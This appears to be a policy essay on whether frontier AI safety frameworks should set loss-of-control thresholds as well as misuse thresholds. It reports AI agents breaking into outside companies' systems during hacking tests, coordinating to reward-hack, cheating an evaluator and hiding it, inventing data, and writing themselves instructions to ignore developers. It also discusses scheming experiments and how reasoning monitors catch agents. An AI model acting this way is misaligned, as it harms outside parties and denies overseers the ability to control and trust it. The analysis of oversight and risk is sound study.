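A good track record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's estimates for rare events, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred is affected. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the cautious forecaster loses very little on each of those, so the average difference in their scores is about one part in ten thousand. Ordinary variation in the scores is so much larger that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with confidence, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate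 every rare danger by a factor of a thousand without the track record revealing it.

The argument also has a political side. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and that anyone who proposes burdensome restrictions has to justify the numbers behind them.

This criticism of the numbers is largely convincing. It is less convincing as a reason to have no threshold, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't use it that way. They question the use of forecasts in public policy but say forecasts may help companies, which set most thresholds. They also want governments to adopt policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible. A threshold that requires more protection once a model reaches a certain capability comes fairly close to this, because it adds little burden before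 then. A threshold that halts development does not fit, because restricting AI development is the policy they most want governments to reject.

Two further points weaken the argument. Extinction is the extreme case, and a loss of control that shut down hospitals and ports for a month would be closer to events in the historical record. Predictions about the effects of restrictions are also uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about a unique event.

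### What Kapoor and Narayanan say now

Kapoor and Narayanan are best known for *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, in which they compare AI to electricity and the internet and object to treating it as something like a separate species. In September 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, they published a reassessment, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). In it they agree with the AI safety community that technical and policy measures to prevent such incidents are urgently needed. They say they were "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had paid too little attention to the dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model.

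They still regard the incidents as primarily a security problem, and they think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the best-known one. They reject the assumption that an agent outside human control is inherently catastrophic. They also argue that agents misbehaved visibly while still far from able to cause serious harm, and were bad at hiding their traces, which suggests that warnings will come early. This bears on the Forum's fourth test, because if they are right, loss of control would not necessarily arrive without warning. It could still be irreversible if people ignored the warnings.

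The 2024 essay should no longer be cited as if its authors thought loss of control could be ignored, but their 2026 position does suggest a more careful case for excluding it from the thresholds. They prefer to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological risks and military AI, and defend against each. On this view, a company might set a threshold for what an uncontrolled agent could do, without a separate one for loss of control.

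This approach has some merit, because harms are easier to specify than control. But the cyber threshold would then have to apply to an agent that attacks a network on its own as well as to a criminal who uses the agent. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves single out cyberattacks as urgent because agents can carry them out autonomously. A framework that applied the threshold to both cases would no longer be limited to misuse, whatever the category was called.

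### Is misuse any easier to estimate?

If the lack of a reliable probability is a reason to exclude loss of control, it should also be a reason to exclude any other risk that lacks one. Biological misuse is a good comparison because hardly anyone in the debate wants to exclude it.

Raman and colleagues cite a contested estimate that a laboratory accident could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, a 23-fold range. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts in the tournament spanned a wider, 48-fold range, but the difference is not large enough to make one risk look known and the other unknown. The comparison is rough because the first range is for an accident rate and the second shows how far people's opinions differ. The gap between forecasts also widens to a factor of at least 100 if the general forecasters are included.

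Besides, the pandemic estimate is about accidents. An analyst who studies accidents can at least count laboratories and infected workers. To estimate the chance of a deliberate attack with AI's help, the analyst would need to know how many people want to kill on that scale, how many of them would try, how much a model would help them, and whether anyone would stop them. These people hide their intentions and change their plans. There is little reason to think that analysts know the probability of a deliberate AI-assisted pandemic better than that of an accidental one, and some reason to think they know it less well.

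Defenders of misuse-only thresholds can reasonably reply that misuse has known actors and precedents, and that researchers can measure uplift. The Forum also says that CBRN and cyber threats, unlike autonomous behaviour, have historical precedents. The precedents for cyberattacks now include attacks that used AI. According to Veiga, Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies.

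The precedents help little with the worst cases, though. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that terrorism, unlike AI, has killed enough people for an analyst to fit a trend to the deaths. But titotal thinks such data are mostly unreliable in the range that matters. A trend fitted to bombings and shootings is a poor guide to the odds of a pathogen killing millions, and a worse one to how AI would change those odds.

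Uplift is the better point, because loss of control has no equally clean measure. But an uplift trial only shows whether a model has reached a capability threshold. It doesn't show how many people outside the experiment will attempt an attack, so the likelihood of harm remains about as uncertain as before. Misuse therefore has a real advantage in testing capabilities and counting small incidents, but a much smaller one in estimating the probability of catastrophe, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about.

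### How other fields treat events that have not happened

Nuclear engineers routinely estimate the likelihood of accidents that have never occurred. As the Forum explains, their estimates often rest on the historical failure rates of components. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and engineers can tell from the reactor's design which combinations of failures would be dangerous. Regulators can then set a limit for such accidents.

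AI developers can't simply copy this approach, because a model is not an assembly of parts with known failure rates. The Forum says that estimates of frontier AI risk are mostly qualitative, and that the numbers that do exist often come from expert consultation. The nuclear case shows that people can set a limit for an event that has never happened, but the approach depends on counting smaller failures, which AI has only begun to produce.

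Terrorism insurance is a closer parallel. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes a programme that the US government set up in 2002, when many people thought terrorism was uninsurable. Certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government pays most of the losses above a set level. Since 2016 the Treasury has also run an annual exercise in which it invents an attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017.

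In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers get the coordinates of the crash, the kinds of buildings affected and an assumption about how soon the cloud service recovers, and have to work out the property damage, lost business and disability claims. In another modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants, total losses came to more than $240 billion. The insurers estimate losses without having to say how likely the attack is.

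Carpenter and colleagues propose the same exercise for AI, and the programme they want to copy costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. They admit that the analogy is limited, because an AI catastrophe could be global and one failure could set off others, whereas the Treasury's scenarios are narrow and specific. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) describes insurers as pulling back from AI. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Sellers (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

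A bigger difference is that the terrorism programme doesn't prohibit anything. Its threshold determines when the government starts sharing losses, and nobody has to stop an activity because of it. The precedent does show that people can assess the severity of an unprecedented event in a disciplined way without first agreeing on its probability. A developer could do the same for, say, a model that disables its own monitoring and spreads through a cloud provider's network. The developer would then have to work back from the loss to a capability that testers can look for, and the insurers' exercise doesn't help with that step.

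### What the experiments on scheming support

Much of the laboratory evidence for loss of control comes from studies of scheming, which researchers define as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise this work by comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Their team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, so they had no incentive to play down the danger.

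The ape research began with striking results. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers raised the animals almost as their own children, noted down the most impressive signs and rarely asked whether chance could explain them. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that Nim's longest "sentence", at 16 signs, was begging for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

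Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the scheming studies: reliance on anecdotes, weak control conditions, vague theory, and language that attributes human mental states to models. One experiment gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then learned that its developers wanted something different and that it could achieve its own goal by, for example, disabling an oversight mechanism. Models sometimes took such steps. They may have done so because they tend to resist oversight or because they were obeying a forceful instruction, and the experiment as described doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

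Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the methods are too weak for strong claims "either way", and they want better research because they take the risk seriously. Using their paper to argue for leaving out loss of control would therefore go against what it says. They also give three reasons to think that scheming is possible in principle. Training often rewards something slightly different from what people want, the text that models learn from is full of human deceit, and AI agents already set themselves intermediate goals that nobody gave them, such as downloading software to finish a coding task.

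The criticism is also weaker against evidence of capability than against evidence of propensity. If a researcher tells a model to copy itself to another server and it succeeds, the result still shows that the model can do it, even though the instruction spoils the result as evidence of what the model tends to do. A capability threshold needs only evidence of what the model can do, so the criticism leaves the case for a threshold on self-replication and autonomy mostly intact.

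Setting a threshold for deception is harder. Summerfield and colleagues accept that models can deceive when instructed to, so existing models have already crossed any threshold set at the mere ability to deceive. A useful threshold would need to be based on either how skilfully a model deceives or how often it does so unprompted. The critics trust measurements of unprompted deception least.

Similar complaints have followed the 2026 incidents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. That is a fair complaint about headlines, but a loss-of-control threshold doesn't depend on the word. It concerns whether people can still direct and stop a system, regardless of whether the system wants anything.

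Misuse tests have a related weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a model's exam results are very weak evidence of what it will do in real work. The Forum's example of a dangerous capability, taken from Meta's 2025 framework, is "PhD level proficiency in biology". A company that tested for this with an exam could read too much into the score as easily as others have read too much into a story about scheming.

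### Attention and present harms

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that policymakers have focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected the ways AI already endangers people. They point to military surveillance and targeting, including three systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, that they say have contributed to a significant civilian death toll in Gaza. Those are not general-purpose models, but Khlaaf and colleagues see them as a precedent and describe proposals to use commercial models for similar purposes. Adversaries could also exploit the personal data in a commercial model's training set to help find targets. The paper's proposed remedies include removing that data and keeping military systems separate from commercial models.

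A company might conclude that it should spend its limited testing time on harms like these before it worries about losing control of a model, but it can't cite Khlaaf and colleagues to justify dropping a loss-of-control threshold while keeping one for bioweapons. The dangers they call hypothetical are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they hardly discuss loss of control. If their argument removes a threshold from a framework, it removes the one for bioweapons first.

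Raman and colleagues cite the same paper as a reason to list present harms alongside model autonomy and deception. That seems the more natural response to a complaint about neglect, but every extra category takes up testers' time and makes a framework less focused. Khlaaf and colleagues show that policymakers have paid little attention to military targeting, but they offer less evidence that concern about weapons of mass destruction caused this, or that attention would move to targeting if that concern faded.

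The conflict is also weaker than it was in 2024. AI agents have now got into the computers of companies that were not part of the tests, so measures to keep agents under control protect people from present harms as well as speculative ones.

### The cost of false alarms

A threshold that is triggered too early could do harm. Suppose a company announces that a model has crossed its limit for loss of control, delays the release, and then finds that the test was badly designed. Later warnings, including those about biological weapons, would get less attention. Ape language research ended in a similar way. Summerfield and colleagues describe a wholesale withdrawal of funding after Terrace published negative results.

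The way forecasts are scored also tends to push estimates of rare risks upward. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on forecasters who give a rare event no chance and then see it happen, but only a tiny penalty for exaggerating the chance. Forecasters who are unsure therefore do better to choose a figure towards the high end, and a threshold based on such figures would tend to trigger too soon.

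The harm from a false alarm depends on what the threshold triggers. A few months of closer monitoring and tighter access would lose the company some money and convenience. A public halt to development would lose it much more, and would also make people less likely to believe the next warning. This favours a graduated response over having no threshold. A missed alarm could also do more harm than any false one if the loss of control were permanent.

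Ape language research lost credibility because more careful work exposed the poor methods behind its early results, not because researchers had asked the question. Carpenter and colleagues similarly expect that costing scenarios for insurance will make the least plausible ones less prominent and calm some of the fear about AI.

There is little sign yet that the public is tiring of warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the reaction to the 2026 incidents as fierce even though the harm was small, and credit the AI safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies. But that is a single episode that followed real break-ins, so it is little evidence of how people would respond to a series of unfounded warnings.

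### Which objections depend on a number

The lack of a base rate is mainly an argument against a numerical limit, such as a rule that the annual chance of losing control of a model must stay below one in a million. Nobody could show that a company had met such a limit. A threshold defined by a specific capability avoids this problem. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from the research centre CSET, recommends tools for handling uncertainty that don't require anyone to state a probability.

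Capability thresholds don't avoid the problem altogether. Raman and colleagues note that capability tests can contain an unstated tolerance for risk. A company that sets its limit at the point where a model copies itself once in a laboratory must think the danger is closer than a company that waits until copies can survive determined efforts to remove them. Both companies have judged likelihood and harm, and leaving out the number makes their judgements harder to see and criticise.

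The other objections apply whether or not a threshold includes a number. Disagreement about pathways makes it hard to choose any capability to limit, and weak experiments undermine any threshold based on what a model tends to do. The case for excluding loss of control can fairly claim only that both problems are worse there than for misuse. Worries about attention and false alarms would count against every threshold in a framework, including the one for biological weapons, although false alarms are more likely where tests are less mature.

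For this kind of uncertainty, Raman and colleagues recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. That advice has a drawback for loss of control, because a worse test needs a wider margin, and a wide margin on a bad test will produce many false alarms, which could discredit the threshold.

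## What did the incidents and risk reviews of 2025 and 2026 show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. More incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic came to light over the next two months. Much of the earlier evidence on loss of control came from experiments designed to see whether a model would misbehave. The 2026 incidents happened on real networks and the companies did not intend them, so they are harder to dismiss as products of a contrived test. But they are messier than experiments, and most of what the public knows about them comes from the companies.

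### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could hack. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. Some of the tasks may have no solution. To see the most the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the full safeguards of its public products. Most of the activity came from a research model, similar in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never planned to release.

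OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, on isolated machines without internet access. Since May, however, agents in its training runs had been getting online and leaving messages for one another. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how significant it was. Staff cleaned up the affected service and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were online and exchanging messages again.

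The agents then searched other companies' computers for ExploitGym's answers. On 9 July one agent took control of part of an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. From 11 July agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Between 13 and 19 July they also moved further into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

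Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own tests. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to discover the connection the next day. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the research model and told the public on 21 July.

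The harm was small. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models, datasets or software. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset, and agents got into four accounts on other online services. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

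The incident is strong evidence of capability. Over several days, the agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in real systems without anyone directing the steps. Recorded Future, a cybersecurity company, describes it as the first known case of a model apparently carrying out a whole cyberattack independently, though with techniques mostly familiar from human attacks. But the agents used an enormous amount of computing power and shared their discoveries, so a single agent with an ordinary amount might have achieved much less.

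The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied their own weights, the numbers that make up a model, out of OpenAI. They attacked other companies' systems while running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end the episode by stopping its own tests. By the end, the agents had gained a good deal of access to OpenAI's network and might have been able to copy themselves, but OpenAI's account contains no sign that they tried.

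### What the agents were after

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it looked hopeless.

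Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But some had read the published description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do. In many cases the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days, even though this could not raise their scores.

Their written reasoning shows that some agents had information that should have stopped them. One paused after noting that attacking a real outside company was probably unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Others described the break-in as unethical and took no further part. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This last behaviour looks most like the power seeking that some proposals name as a precursor,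 although it still took place during a test.

*Lessons from a Chimp* criticised earlier experiments because a forceful instruction could explain the behaviour. That explanation works less well here, because OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that helped to produce the research model, which suggests that training reinforced them. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the case a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend. That seems right. Such behaviour is misalignment in the ordinary sense, but it is very different from having a lasting aim of escaping human control.

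The tendency also depended heavily on the setting. When OpenAI later tested models with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, the rate at which they compromised infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. This is reassuring about the public product, but less so about internal deployment, where OpenAI had left many of those protections off.

OpenAI's findings need some independent support. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted in advance that METR's review would be brief and cover a specific set of questions, so the review was never going to be a full investigation of the causes.

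### The UN panel's reading

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, in August 2025. The panel released its first thematic brief, about the incident, on 21 September 2026. The brief's summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, treats the incident as an unusually clear warning, from outside the laboratory, of one way people could lose control of AI, in which capable agents might pursue goals that conflict with what people intended.

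Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, explained the warning in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and in Bengio's view all three had now been present together outside a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also chaired, gives three similar conditions, so the panel was applying an existing theory to a new case.

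The incident fits the theory, but each of the three conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Here the goal was to pass a test, the environment was one company's poorly monitored research network, and the agents lacked either the capability or the inclination to survive a shutdown. With the conditions met to that extent, the result was a break-in that people ended within about two weeks. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations, though it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt.

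The panel firmly concludes that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It accepts that the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it is more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. During the OpenAI tests, agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

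Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a company's misconduct as a technical mystery. They think it should have paid more attention to corporate liability, a tried and tested remedy, and less to an abstract risk of losing control. Much in OpenAI's own account supports them. The company already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

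However, poor security explains only how the agents could reach other companies, not why they broke in once online. Blaming OpenAI also doesn't count against a threshold for loss of control, because a threshold is a rule for companies. If OpenAI had been required to monitor every test of a model this capable, there would have been less of the misconduct that Tucker and colleagues criticize.

### OpenAI's six reports and Anthropic's four break-ins

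OpenAI began publishing reports of misaligned behaviour after outsiders found a case that it had not disclosed. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own and promised rules for disclosure, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

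The rules appeared on 16 September in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself into the summaries it used to keep track of its work, including instructions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
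- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models set out to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source.
- A model searched public code for other people's access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still couldn't get the company earnings it needed, it made them up.
- Models twice uploaded a user's material to public file-hosting sites without asking.
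- Agents used an internal software store to exchange answers between training tasks that OpenAI meant to keep separate.
- Agents that were working together put a workbook on public hosting sites, despite instructions to use only local files.

None of these is nearly as serious as the Hugging Face incident. The worst direct harm would be a leak of somebody's files or a decision based on invented figures. They also add little evidence about capability, because current models can easily upload a file or make up a number.

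The reports are more informative about tendencies. Several of the tasks were ordinary office work, so a general instruction to hack can't explain what the models did. The self-written instructions to ignore the developer are the most relevant to loss of control, because a developer that can't rely on its messages getting through has lost some of its ability to direct the model. The reports show that models do these things but not how often, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and a count of 27 means little without the number of summaries it searched.

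Future reports may help with that. Under the new rules, any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a little investigation within twelve. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, will take longer. The scheme is voluntary, but it could produce a record of small failures like the ones nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of large failures.

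Anthropic's incidents look similar to the one at Hugging Face but support a weaker conclusion. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the open internet. The incidents therefore show that the models can break into real systems, but much less about what they would do if they knew the targets were real.

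The search for these cases was thorough in the end. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, from January 2026. The company discovered that one only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. (The UK AI Security Institute has separately reported unsanctioned behaviour by another Claude model in its own tests.)

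Most of these cases were discovered late. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, outsiders exposed the wiki posts, and Anthropic took seven months to find its fourth break-in. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, which is hard to dispute on this evidence.

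### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Companies have also begun to publish their own estimates of the risk from misalignment, and outside reviewers have begun to check them. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The report covered the models that Anthropic had deployed by that summer. Until then, Anthropic's framework had come into force mainly because of misuse. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared the same day. Early in 2026, METR ran a wider pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

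By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and it expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It considers it very unlikely that a model has a severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. If one did, it thinks it only "somewhat likely" that Anthropic would prevent a catastrophe. The case therefore relies heavily on the claim that no such misalignment exists. Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence for that claim.

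Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk in July 2026 had indeed been low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train models to behave well, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

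This matters for thresholds because a safety argument that rests on limited capability stops working when capability grows. Somebody has to notice when that happens, and setting a capability threshold means deciding beforehand what to look for. A company without one could keep repeating last year's conclusion after the main reason for it no longer applied.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. They gave an expert judgement of the report's argument but ran no new tests, so their review adds no direct evidence of what the models can do or tend to do. It supports the view that catastrophic harm was unlikely in July, but gives little basis for predicting how long that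 will last.

METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out in November and covered automated AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Those findings are compatible, since an early warning ought to come before the danger. It is more troubling that reviewers with extensive private data could not reach a firmer conclusion than "plausible". One difficulty is that the models now do so well on Anthropic's best research tests that the company can no longer learn much from the scores.

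### The incidents on Apollo's scale

Judged by the damage they did, all these incidents count as deviation, the lowest of Apollo's three degrees, which Apollo does not consider loss of control. The next degree, bounded loss of control, begins at $1.4 billion in losses, and nobody has suggested losses near that amount. OpenAI uses "loss of control" in much the same way. It calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and describes real loss of control as something more capable models could make possible.

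The Hugging Face incident fits the deviation category less well on persistence. A deviation is easy to contain, and these agents were easy to stop once OpenAI understood what was happening. But a first clean-up had failed, and OpenAI then took eleven days to notice that the agents were loose again. The incident was arguably a loss of control for those eleven days under the UN panel's definition, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. It is probably best to call it a deviation that people contained late, and to treat the delay as more worrying than the damage.

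The other cases are easier to place on the scale. The six reports and the wiki posts describe deviations or something milder. Anthropic's four break-ins were also deviations, caused largely by a human mistake. METR's reviews don't belong on the scale because they assess a risk rather than an event.

### Is the risk now observable?

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that events now support arguments about loss of control that were once theoretical. The organisation, which advises people on careers, has considered loss of control the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and it believes a global catastrophe is possible within one to ten years. Techdirt objects to calling agents "rogue" but accepts the basic facts, and it had counted three major cases of agents evading containment by early September.

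People can now observe the early steps toward loss of control. Agents have acted outside their instructions, hidden things from the people who check them and moved through networks they had no permission to enter. This has happened at more than one company and in more than one kind of task. Companies can therefore no longer object that a loss-of-control threshold would deal only with events that nobody has seen.

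The other view is that containable failures are weak evidence about uncontainable ones. 80,000 Hours concedes that the incidents have done no significant damage. Nobody has explained well how a break-in to steal test answers relates to a permanent loss of control, and many more such break-ins would not clarify the connection. A permanent loss would require agents that survive a shutdown and keep their access while people try to remove them, and the agents at OpenAI did neither.

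Both views can be right, because they are about different questions. The incidents are a good reason to set limits on the precursors and to apply those limits during testing and internal deployment. They are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, or at what level of capability it would become possible.

On the second view, people should also take only limited comfort from how the incidents ended. Security experts told Fried and Sabin that basic precautions could have prevented many of them, and Kapoor and Narayanan think that agents' clumsiness at covering their tracks will give people early warning of worse. These agents did cover their tracks badly, but OpenAI's monitoring software would have caught them largely because they wrote down what they were doing. It would be far less useful against a model that left its plans out of its written reasoning.

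## What is left without a limit if thresholds cover only misuse?

Supporters of a wider scope can make their case without showing that people are likely to lose control of an AI model, because a misuse-only framework would have gaps even if a company followed it perfectly. One of those gaps also weakens the protection against misuse.

### A cap on part of the risk

Suppose a company promises to keep the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event from misuse of its model at or below 1 in 10,000, and estimates of the yearly chance of an equally deadly event from loss of control run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. (These numbers are invented.) If the misuse risk is right at its cap and the two risks are independent, the company has kept its promise, but the yearly chance of at least one such event ranges from about 1 in 10,000 under the lowest estimate to about 1 in 100 under the highest.

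The size of the uncapped risk also determines how much the cap reduces total risk. If the company made misuse ten times less likely, total risk would fall by almost 90% under the lowest estimate and by less than 1% under the highest. A company that doesn't know which estimate is right can't tell how much safer another year of work on misuse would make its model.

Even if 1 in 100 is just a guess, loss of control matters to anyone who gives that guess a small chance of being right. Someone who is 99% sure that the true figure is 1 in a million, and sees a 1% chance that it is 1 in 100, should put the overall chance at about 1 in 10,000, which equals the whole allowance for misuse.

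That result is worrying, but there is also reason to doubt it. Nearly all of it comes from a small chance that a large number is right, and as Narayanan and Kapoor showed, we can't tell from a forecaster's track record whether such small chances are exaggerated. The example shows that the total has no known limit, but the total may not be high.

Without a stopping rule, the argument would also require a limit for every risk that a framework leaves out, because each one adds to the total. A reasonable rule would require a separate limit only where a risk could do harm on the same scale as the capped one and its plausible range reaches above the cap. In the example, loss of control meets both conditions and offensive language doesn't. Large-scale discrimination is harder to classify because nobody counts its harm in deaths.

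Real frameworks are looser than the example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that none of the twelve companies it studied had stated a tolerance that combined a harm's severity with its probability. xAI's 2025 framework came closest to the imbalance in the example. It gave a figure for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but set no tolerance for loss of control. The misuse figure had no probability attached, so it was not strictly a cap. In practice, then, the complaint is that companies have set at least a rough limit for misuse and often none for loss of control.

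### Before release

Misuse thresholds usually take effect at release, because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach. Until then, the main misuse risks are theft and malicious employees, which a company can handle with ordinary security. Loss of control doesn't depend on outsiders, so it could happen before release, when a model in training may already be running code and using tools on the company's network.

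OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how this timing works in one company's rules. The version of April 2025 has thresholds in three areas, each with a High and a Critical level:

| Threshold | During development or internal use | Before public release |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse |
| Cybersecurity, High | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Safeguards against misuse |
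| AI self-improvement, High | Security controls | No further specific safeguards |
| Critical in any of the three | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Same |

At the High level, only the cybersecurity row requires protection against the model's own behaviour. OpenAI reasoned that a highly autonomous model able to get past its sandbox (the isolated computer it runs on) or its monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI had therefore foreseen something like the Hugging Face break-in fifteen months before it happened. But it applied the requirement to large-scale internal deployment, and the agents escaped during tests where it had not applied its usual safeguards.

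OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that retrospective testing suggests the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. But OpenAI never planned to release the main research model involved, so a threshold that applied only at release would not have covered it.

Testing for misuse can itself create a risk of losing control of a model. To find out how well a model can hack, testers may have to remove some of the safeguards that would make it refuse or hold back, as OpenAI did in July in what it describes as routine testing. A misuse-only framework gives a company a reason to run its most capable models with these safeguards removed, but sets no limit on that risk.

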